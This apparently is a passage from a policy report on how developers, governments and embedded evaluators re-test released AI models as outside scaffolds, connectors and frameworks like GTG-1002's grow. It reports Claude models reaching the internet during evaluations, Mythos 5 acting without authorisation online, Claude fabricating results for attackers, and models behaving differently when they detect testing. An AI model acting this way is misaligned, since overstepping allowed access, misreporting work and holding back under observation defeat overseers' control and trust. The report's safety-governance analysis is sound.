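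Microsoft comes closest to promising the first of these. Its framework provides for a check every six months on progress in fine-tuning and tooling, two of the main ways a released model can become more capable. A model that does well enough on this first check goes on to what Microsoft calls a deeper capability assessment, in which the company rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. According to METR, Microsoft also has capability thresholds and a commitment to full elicitation, so a change in the results can lead to a decision. The first check is the weak point, because if Microsoft runs it in a poor scaffold, it may never get to the deeper assessment.

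Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, twice as often as Microsoft, though this is only a goal. METR found neither capability thresholds nor a commitment to full elicitation in Naver's policy. Naver could therefore meet its goal by running only the control, which repeats last quarter's test in last quarter's scaffold, and skipping a test in a new scaffold.

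Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the report must cover every publicly available model, including older ones. For each model, Anthropic promises to describe the capability tests and their results, explain the safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

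The policy sets no maximum age for the tests. Anthropic has to describe its safeguards as they stand on the report's coverage date, but it could support its claims about capability with results from before the model's release. It has promised to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and gives capability tests as an example. A conscientious team might well take that as a reason to try new scaffolds, but the policy doesn't require it. Under version 2.2, by contrast, six months of accumulated improvements in scaffolds and other methods could require a new assessment of an existing model.

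Anthropic also publishes risk analyses between its regular reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new scaffold for an older model meets neither condition. A regular report's coverage date may be up to 30 days before publication, so with six months between reports, readers could be relying on information about seven months old just before the next one comes out.

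Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a misalignment chapter of more than 65 pages, which concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on all other models takes up about one page. This emphasis is sensible for misalignment, since the strongest models probably pose most of the risk. It is less reassuring for scaffolds, since people may have spent more than a year building them around an older model.

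### Anthropic's missed deadline

In October 2024, a year after its policy took effect, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation and led to better tests. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

Three days made very little difference, but Anthropic reported more serious problems in the same disclosure. Some tests had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or having the model reason in steps. In one risk area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that its policy then required. The company judged the resulting danger minimal and said it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

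A test that omits well-known elicitation techniques can't measure what outsiders can do with newer ones. If the developer counts it anyway, the next test isn't due for another three or six months, even though the developer has little new evidence. Anthropic therefore made a reasonable trade in extending the interval, provided it used the extra time to improve elicitation. But it could also have kept a quick test every three months, using the best current scaffold, and run the full assessment every six.

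### Government tests after release

Government institutes can test a released model without waiting for its developer's schedule. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released about one to eight months earlier. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

Open-weight models like DeepSeek's suit this kind of testing well. An institute can keep its own copy, which makes the control run reliable, and it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. But CAISI compared different models at one point in time. To learn how much new scaffolds add, it would have to re-test the same copies with them.

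For hosted models, an institute normally needs the company's cooperation to test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Companies can also limit when testing takes place. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed the internet and other systems during security evaluations, which it blamed on an outside company's misconfigured test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It resumed them after adding a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape the test environment and alerts a person.

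The pause didn't concern released models, but re-testing them would pose the same difficulty. Testers need realistic tools to find out what an agent can do, and those tools can let it do real damage. In August, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. The finding concerns the model's behaviour and doesn't show how much a new scaffold added to its abilities.

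Neither the American nor the British tests amount to a schedule that developers must follow. The Trump administration had finalised the details of the American cybersecurity tests by the end of August, and CNA describes those tests as voluntary.

### Limits of repeated tests

The cost rises quickly with the number of models. A company that serves ten models and tests each for four dangers, in three new scaffolds and the old one, needs 160 runs. A maximum-effort ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-6 Astra cost $17,332 to $26,098. If each run cost as much, one round would cost $2.8 million to $4.2 million, before any studies with human participants. A large company can afford this, but an independent evaluator probably can't.

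The company can save money by testing its strongest model first. If that model stays below the warning level in the best new scaffolds, weaker models in the same scaffolds probably will too. Small models can gain more from a scaffold than large ones, as GPT-5.4's nano version did on SWE-Bench Pro, but it still scored below the full model.

The shortcut stops working once the strongest models have crossed a capability threshold. The company relies on safeguards to make those models safe, but it may have released older models with weaker safeguards because they seemed incapable of serious harm. For example, Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 all had ASL-2 safeguards. The model to test first is then the strongest one whose safety argument still depends on it being incapable of serious harm.

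Saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum, can hide improvements. If the old configuration scores 97%, a better scaffold can add at most 3 points, however much it improves the model's real ability. METR has called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks for a similar reason. Harder tests leave room to measure improvement, but they have no earlier score for comparison. Testers can get one by running the old configuration on the harder test too, which is another reason to archive it.

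Some thresholds have no adequate test. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it liked. Repeating such an assessment means asking experts to judge again, and another group may reach a different conclusion about the same model.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, so missing information alone may not explain the difference.

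Anthropic's judgement changed within about three months of the report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November amendment to the company's stock market prospectus. In it, Anthropic said it had met a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, concerning a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Re-testing released models one by one could therefore have missed the change, because it concerned the company's research as a whole.

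A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and says such awareness may be more common than it believes. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has worked with OpenAI on the same problem. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their joint work demonstrated that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour.

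A released model with fixed parameters can't learn about a test between rounds, but a new scaffold can change the clues it sees about whether it is being tested. Suppose the model held back in the original scaffold because the set-up looked artificial, then held back less in a commercial coding tool. The score would rise, and testers would credit the new scaffold with an ability the model already had. If they repeated the test in the original scaffold as a control, they would get the same low score without learning its cause. They would have to look for signs of test recognition in the model's written reasoning, or run both scaffolds on tasks that look equally realistic.

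### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can judge a company's tests only as well as their access allows. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies have since started programmes, but Anthropic's is much closer to the original promise.

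Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team can publish its findings without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

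Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That restriction matters for re-testing because biology is one of the areas where companies still make inability arguments. If a new scaffold made an older model more useful for weapons work, SecureBio might be the first to find out but be unable to publish the finding without Anthropic's permission.

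METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows what the new terms are meant to change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, so it could cover only evidence that Anthropic had chosen to include. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

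METR had far better access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

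Readers have to take much of that result on trust because they can't check the reasoning behind it in full. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

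OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

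Critics say this is far from the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

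In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, so that they would no longer depend on each company's goodwill.

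For re-testing released models, the scope of an outside evaluator's work matters as much as its access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is broad enough for METR to ask when the company last tested an older model and in which scaffold. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and Transluce will study tests of how models behave. Neither has announced plans to measure what released models can do in newer scaffolds. Their pilots, four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce, are also too short to cover two rounds of a six-monthly test.

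## Monitoring the agents that others build on released models

Re-testing a model in current scaffolds requires someone to track what people are building. Monitoring can also reveal a scaffold that is too strong to leave until the next scheduled test. But the evidence is scattered, and no single organisation can see all of it.

### What there is to watch

Many builders publish their work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can find agent frameworks there, which are ready-made scaffolds that work with many models, and connectors, which link an agent to an outside service such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Any compatible agent can use an MCP server, a program that offers tools through this standard, so one new server can extend many released models at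 once. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested models on ordinary computer tasks and found that MCP tools made most models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps. Because the tasks were ordinary, the result doesn't show how much a connector would help an attacker.

Published code rarely comes with a reliable measure of how well it works. Leaderboards provide one, but they are useful here only if they list the agent and the model separately, as Terminal-Bench does. A monitor can then pick one released model and look for new scaffolds that beat that model's previous best score. Research papers explain how a scaffold works and often include the code, so testers can run it themselves.

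A company that hosts a model also has usage records. It receives every request a scaffold sends, including the prompts and the list of tools, even if the builder has never published anything. But the program that decides what to send next usually runs on the builder's computer, so the company has to infer how it works. Finally, investigators sometimes publish reports of misuse, which show what attackers have done with a model.

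| Evidence | Who can see it | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public frameworks and connectors | Anyone | When the builder publishes | Private scaffolds, and how well the public ones work |
| Leaderboards | Anyone | Often weeks after the builder finishes | Scaffolds that nobody submits, and most dangerous tasks |
| Research papers | Anyone | Often months after the work | Work that people keep secret |
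| Usage records | The company hosting the model | While people use the scaffold | Models that run elsewhere |
| Misuse reports | Investigators, then the public | Often months after the misuse | Misuse that nobody detects |

### Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of how a hidden rule changes a coloured grid and has to apply the rule to a new grid. In February 2026, a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on the verified leaderboard with 72.9%. Land built it from three released models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 (Land, 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*).

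The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Depending on the attempt, a model reads the grids as text, sees them as an image, or writes a program that transforms them. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each reads all of them, including the reasoning, and names its two best answers. The system gives two points to a judge's first choice and one to the second, and submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two guesses. The public version of the test has 167 grids to solve, and the judges got seven more of them right than the system would have by choosing the most common answers.

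The table gives the three models' own scores, as Land lists them, and their release dates from Epoch AI's list of models. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, and the official result came out on 3 February 2026.

| Model | Released | Own score | Days from release to submission | Days from release to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Not listed | 27 | 77 |
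| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 37.6% | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 52.9% | 4 | 54 |

Land's abstract gives 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his table credits that entry to Poetiq, an outside developer that had built its own scaffold around the model. This mistake is easy to make when a leaderboard entry carries the model's name.

Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone. It cost about 20 times as much, at $38.99 per puzzle against $1.90, so extra computation explains some of the gain. But spending more on a single model would not have achieved the same result. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, cost $15.72 per puzzle and scored 54.2%.

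Land submitted his system four days after the release of GPT-5.2, and the result came 54 days after the release. He had spent months developing the approach on earlier models, and in December he put the new ones into it. Neither interval is therefore a good measure of how fast outsiders work, and a developer releasing a model can't assume that they will start from nothing. Anyone relying on the leaderboard would have learned the score seven weeks after Land submitted the system.

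We can infer little about dangerous capabilities from this delay. It comes from one puzzle-solving system whose builder wanted to publicize it, and someone else may have reached a similar score earlier without disclosing it. There is also no reason to expect the same delay for laboratory work, where feedback is slower. Land could check his attempts at the public puzzles against known answers. A developer would therefore have no good grounds for using either 4 or 54 days in its estimate of later scaffolds, $\hat s$.

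The case does show a gap in how developers argue for safety. Opus 4.5 scored well below GPT-5.2, yet Land found that it alone solved several puzzles that the other models missed. So a weaker model can add something to a combination even when a stronger one is available. Developers usually make a separate inability argument for each of their own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each have tested their own model thoroughly without learning what the three could do together.

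### How Anthropic noticed GTG-1002

Land wanted his result on a public leaderboard, but attackers have good reason to hide what they build. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company, which hosted the model, found a group that had built its own framework around Claude Code. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

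Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the activity had gone on long enough to trigger its detection systems. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic told the public on 13 November. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the framework was in use before it was detected.

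A scan of public sources would have found most of the parts, since Claude Code was a commercial product, MCP was an open standard, and the group relied mainly on common open-source tools. The scan would not have found the private framework that joined these parts or revealed that anyone was using it. Still, a tester who saw before the attack that these parts were available could have built a similar scaffold and measured what Claude could do in it.

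Someone also has to interpret usage records, and a dangerous scaffold may not stand out by the usual measures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, but it used 30 distinct attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers with medium scores. It stood out because its scaffold let the model carry out many stages of an operation without human help. The standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for that, so Anthropic is developing its own ways to detect it. The study covers only attackers the company caught, so it can't show how many such scaffolds Anthropic missed.

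High activity also doesn't prove that a scaffold works well. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated what it had achieved for GTG-1002 and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its claims. Measuring how much a scaffold like theirs adds to the model's capability would still require controlled tests.

Private scaffolds can become public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months after the account of GTG-1002, reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding. A public scan in late 2026 would therefore find much of the scaffolding it would have missed a year earlier.

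In the cyber cases it reported, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Attackers may have avoided the more capable models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the misuse. Either way, a company that monitored only its most capable models would have missed all of these cases.

### The AI Agent Index and other surveys

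Several research groups and websites keep lists of agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first public database of deployed agentic systems. It records each system's components, uses and safety practices, and reports that developers said much more about what their agents could do than about how they managed the risks.

The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more detail, with 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents and a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, 13 automate business tasks and 5 mainly operate a web browser or a computer. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A monitor can use this information to see which products a change in one model family could affect.

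The Index is much less useful for finding out how capable those agents are. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. When they asked companies to correct their entries, only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey is also annual, so a powerful scaffold built in January 2026 would not appear until a later edition.

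AIAgentsList.com lists more than 600 agents and products, far more than the Index. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard does measure performance on nine benchmarks, but it has stopped adding new models. None of the three can show when a new scaffold has made an old model more dangerous.

### Tracking connectors

Connectors are easier to follow than complete agents because they share a standard format. In 2025 a single marketplace already listed more than 16,800 MCP servers, according to *ADR* (2026), which presents a security system for companies that use agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, built a much larger monitoring system at AISI. He did it in four steps:

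1. He searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers created since November 2024, which gave 73,338 candidates.
2. He removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had marked with a star, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.
3. He had a language model sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or change something, and by the kind of work they support. Human experts checked samples.
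4. He added monthly download figures, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

Tools that let an agent change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Public connectors can appear months before the big companies offer the same function. An unofficial Google Calendar server was on GitHub by 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its product in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. In this case, monitoring would have given four to eight months' warning of a new function for ordinary users. The same method could track connectors for laboratory equipment or security testing. A rise in their numbers would be a reason to run a test, although it would not show that any model could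 use them to cause serious harm.

Downloads are a weak measure of use because they count installations, not how often agents call tools, and leave out servers that run remotely. Stein thinks they may mostly show what developers are trying out. He also recorded each server's tools on a single date, so his data would not show a powerful tool added to an existing server later.

General-purpose tools also make monitoring harder, because a connector that controls a browser, unlike one that moves money, could be used for almost anything. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein suggests tracking published instructions for particular tasks as well, since they reveal more about what people want an agent to do. He warns that his method will stop being useful if agents start making their own tools as they need them. That may already be starting, since the share of new servers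 that show signs of being made with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

An organisation can also search its own computers for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the configuration files agents leave behind, which can reveal an agent even when it isn't running. But the detector reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses connectors a programmer has set up for a single project. It also needs access to the machine, which an attacker will not give.

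### What monitoring misses

Even a perfect public scan covers only what builders choose to publish. For private scaffolds, monitors depend on usage records, and the more thoroughly a company inspects these, the less privacy its customers have. A coding agent's requests may contain trade secrets or personal data, and nearly all of them come from people doing nothing wrong. A company can limit the intrusion by having software look for suspicious patterns and letting staff read only the cases it flags. Some patterns, such as requests that arrive faster than any person could type, can be detected without anyone reading the content, but they show only that an agent is running, not what it can do.

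Some customers arrange for the company to keep no records. ARC Prize ran the official test of Land's system in OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode, presumably to keep its unpublished puzzles secret, so OpenAI had no stored copies of those requests to study later. This protection is sensible for a test, but it would also hide a dangerous scaffold from any later search.

Open-weight models are harder to monitor. When people run one on their own computers, the developer gets no usage records. A cloud company that hosts the model for customers may have some, but only for its own service. Monitors then have to rely on public sources and reports from victims. Late discovery also does the most damage with these models, because nobody can recall them.

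Popularity is easy to measure, but using it to decide which agents to monitor can miss some of them. To enter the Index, an agent needs at least 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that is large or prominent enough. It must also be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people can use without programming skills. These rules suit a survey of widely used agents, but they exclude both scaffolds described above, since Land's system only solves puzzles and GTG-1002's framework was private. Stein also misses some scaffolds by dropping servers without a star.

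Monitors would do better to start with the scaffolds that score best on tasks resembling the dangerous ones than with the most popular scaffolds. A scaffold may be popular only because it is convenient. METR's own scaffolds matched Claude Code and Codex, which far more people use. A strong scaffold also need not be expensive to build or run. One person developed Land's system with help from AI tools, and a complete run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400.

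### Who should do the work

Each developer has to monitor the use of its own models, because no one else has the records. It can also act on what it finds by banning an account or testing the model again. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. It would lose track of an attacker who moved to another company's model, and with a system like Land's, three companies would each hold a different part of the evidence. Developers also have a financial interest in not finding a reason to restrict a product.

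An industry body could combine these parts. Anthropic says it shares findings with industry partners where appropriate, so it decides what to share. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum could set rules for what members must report to one another and how quickly. It could pass on a description of a dangerous scaffold without revealing customers' data. But companies outside the body would have no duty to take part, and members might hold back information that could help a competitor.

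A government institute is better placed than developers to scan public sources. It can do this once for every model, which is cheaper than having each developer repeat the search, and it has no product to protect. AISI has shown that this is feasible. Stein's monitor was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants to understand how agents could affect the financial system. He recommends using public tools for early scanning, then interviews, surveys and usage data once there is a specific question. A regulator may be able to require companies to answer a survey, but an institute without legal powers has to ask for their help.

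An institute should keep a public list of the strongest scaffolds for each kind of dangerous task, and developers should search their own records for private ones. They can pass on warnings about those through an industry body. Developers would then test their hosted models in the listed scaffolds, under rules that define which findings oblige them to act. The institute should test open-weight models itself, because it can't count on the original developers to do so.

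## Events that oblige a developer to reassess a released model

When a monitor finds a powerful new scaffold, the developer may still decide that the finding is unimportant or leave it for the next scheduled test. A trigger limits that freedom because the developer has committed in advance to reassessing the model.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a developer keeps 100 probe tasks, which are quick exercises that testers can run in any promising new scaffold. It could adopt this rule: if a new scaffold raises a released model's score on the probe tasks by 10 points, the head of safety testing must start a full re-evaluation within five working days and finish it within thirty. The rule has five parts:

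1. The signal is the gain on the probe tasks.
2. The level at which the trigger fires is 10 points.
3. The deadline is five working days to start and thirty to finish.
4. The person responsible is the head of safety testing.
5. The required action is a full re-evaluation.

A rule for reassessing a released model is weaker if it lacks a trigger level, a deadline, someone responsible or a specified action. Without a trigger level, people argue about whether a capability gain is large enough after they have seen it, when customers may already depend on the model. Google DeepMind says it may test more often if its buffer no longer seems adequate, but it doesn't set a level at which it must. Without a deadline, the developer can agree that a reassessment is necessary and keep postponing it. If nobody is responsible, each team can assume that another is dealing with the signal. If the rule doesn't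 specify the action, a short memo could count as a reassessment.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took its current form in April 2026, sets an unusually precise threshold for requiring further tests before release. Testers give the model simple capture-the-flag exercises in several categories, with ten attempts at each exercise. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and doesn't release it until testers have run harder, more realistic tests. Otherwise, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. The framework makes the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the rating.

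Meta's rule does not need a deadline because the model stays unreleased until the tests are finished. A deadline matters much more after release, because people keep using the model while the developer investigates.

### Changes by the developer and changes by outsiders

A developer knows when it is about to retrain a released model, give it a new tool or publish its parameters, so it can test first and hold back the change until it has the results. It cannot do this when an outsider builds a scaffold for the model. Policies therefore need two kinds of trigger: a check that the developer must pass before making its own changes, and an alert that sets a deadline for reassessment when others make changes. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta mostly contain the first kind.

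OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new models and to significant changes in how the company offers an existing one. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, publishing its parameters or adding major features can all require a new review if the earlier safety reports no longer apply. For scaffolds built outside the company, OpenAI makes only a general promise to reassess its tests as elicitation techniques change, without setting a level of improvement that would oblige it to act.

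Google DeepMind's framework calls for a new assessment only when a later version of a model is materially more capable. Amazon promises to retest a released model before any major update that could meaningfully increase its capabilities. According to METR's comparison, Amazon also commits to safeguards once its tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. But these rules for new versions would not require either company to retest a model if an outsider built a better scaffold for it.

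Meta gives scaffolds more attention. It promises a new report when it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, and its examples of such changes include new tools and agent scaffolding. It presumes that smaller changes leave the model's risk rating unchanged. But five scaffold updates that each add 3 points add 15 points in total, even if none of them is material by itself. Meta avoids this problem for extra training computation by comparing the new version with the last one that had a published report, but it doesn't specify a similar baseline for scaffolds.

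Meta also promises to update a report promptly when "a change in circumstances" materially alters its earlier risk assessment. An outside scaffold could count as such a change, but Meta's two examples are a major incident involving the model and a release with fewer restrictions, such as a move from closed access to published parameters. Meta doesn't say how much a scaffold would have to add to the model's capabilities, or how many days "promptly" allows.

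| Company | Its own change | An outsider's new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New review after significant changes to how it offers a model | General promise to reassess tests as techniques change |
| Google DeepMind | New assessment of a materially more capable version | May test more often, but has no fixed level |
| Amazon | New tests before a major update | No specific trigger |
| Meta | New report if tools or scaffolds materially increase dangerous capabilities | Update if circumstances materially alter the risk assessment |

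Meta tries to account for outside scaffolds before release. When it prepares a model for testing, it considers the tools and scaffolds already available elsewhere, and it may examine what the model could do in combination with other models. That could reveal a combined system like Land's, but Meta's approach, like Google DeepMind's similar one, can't cover scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet.

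For its possible future tests of whether models can control drones and other machines, Meta suggests using only public scaffolds. It reasons that anyone with a highly effective private scaffold probably has the resources to build a specialised model anyway. This may be true of drone swarms, but it's a poor guide for other dangers, since a strong scaffold can be cheap to build, as Land's was.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

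OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, much of which dates from 2023.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, including its weak provision for outside scaffolds, probably remained in force in early November. On 1 September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing framework and linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version from 7 October to 9 November, although it does list an updated Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

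Two other announcements from those weeks concern OpenAI's own models: an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. They fit the general pattern that companies publish new safety documents when they change or release something themselves.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Code. The new document describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, so a delay in rewriting the Preparedness Framework affects both documents.

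OpenAI's November proposal for industry-wide capability limits would add another trigger for reassessment. According to InfoCom, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a limit. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. Its published perplexity scores come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A trigger based on perplexity alone would also miss outside scaffolds, for the reason given earlier.

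### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has written the most detailed public rules for reassessing released models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, but the chapter assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have to follow these rules. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

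The Code combines a buffer with checks after release. Under Measure 4.1, developers define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also add a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This margin must account for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment and the possibility that safeguards fail. Under-elicitation corresponds to $\hat u$ in the earlier release rule, and the later capability gains correspond to $\hat s$ and $\hat m$.

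Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not set its size. The Gilbert + Tobin summary cited earlier says that developers must quantify the margin, but the Code also accepts qualitative risk estimates, such as a rating of "moderate" or "critical". A developer could apparently comply by explaining its margin in words. It must send the details to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, which can then challenge the explanation.

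The Code requires tiers for cyberattack risk, including one that the model has not reached. Astra is already at the top cyber level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI would need to define a further cyber tier to satisfy the Code for Astra.

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer describes and justifies in its safety framework. The developer can define these points by time, training computation, user access, computing power per task or the tools available to the model. It could therefore sensibly include a trigger for new scaffolds, but it could also comply by choosing only dates and its own product launches. If a light test gives a worrying result, the developer must test more thoroughly or repeat the full risk assessment.

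The light tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation, so a developer that runs them in a poor scaffold may never reach the full assessment. Microsoft's first check has the same weakness.

Appendix 3.2 sets much stricter standards for that assessment. Testers have to elicit at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and match the scaffolds and tools people will probably use with the model. This includes software that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows about it and can't rule out similar use of its own model. For instance, if attackers have built an effective scaffold around a competitor's model, the developer may have to test its own model in that scaffold.

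Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor released models. The suggested methods include public leaderboards, privacy-preserving usage records, and searches of software repositories and public forums. These are only examples, so a developer could rely mainly on user feedback and learn very little about new scaffolds.

The same measure requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. An evaluator with this access could test new scaffolds without waiting for the developer. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Under the access programme described earlier, by contrast, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

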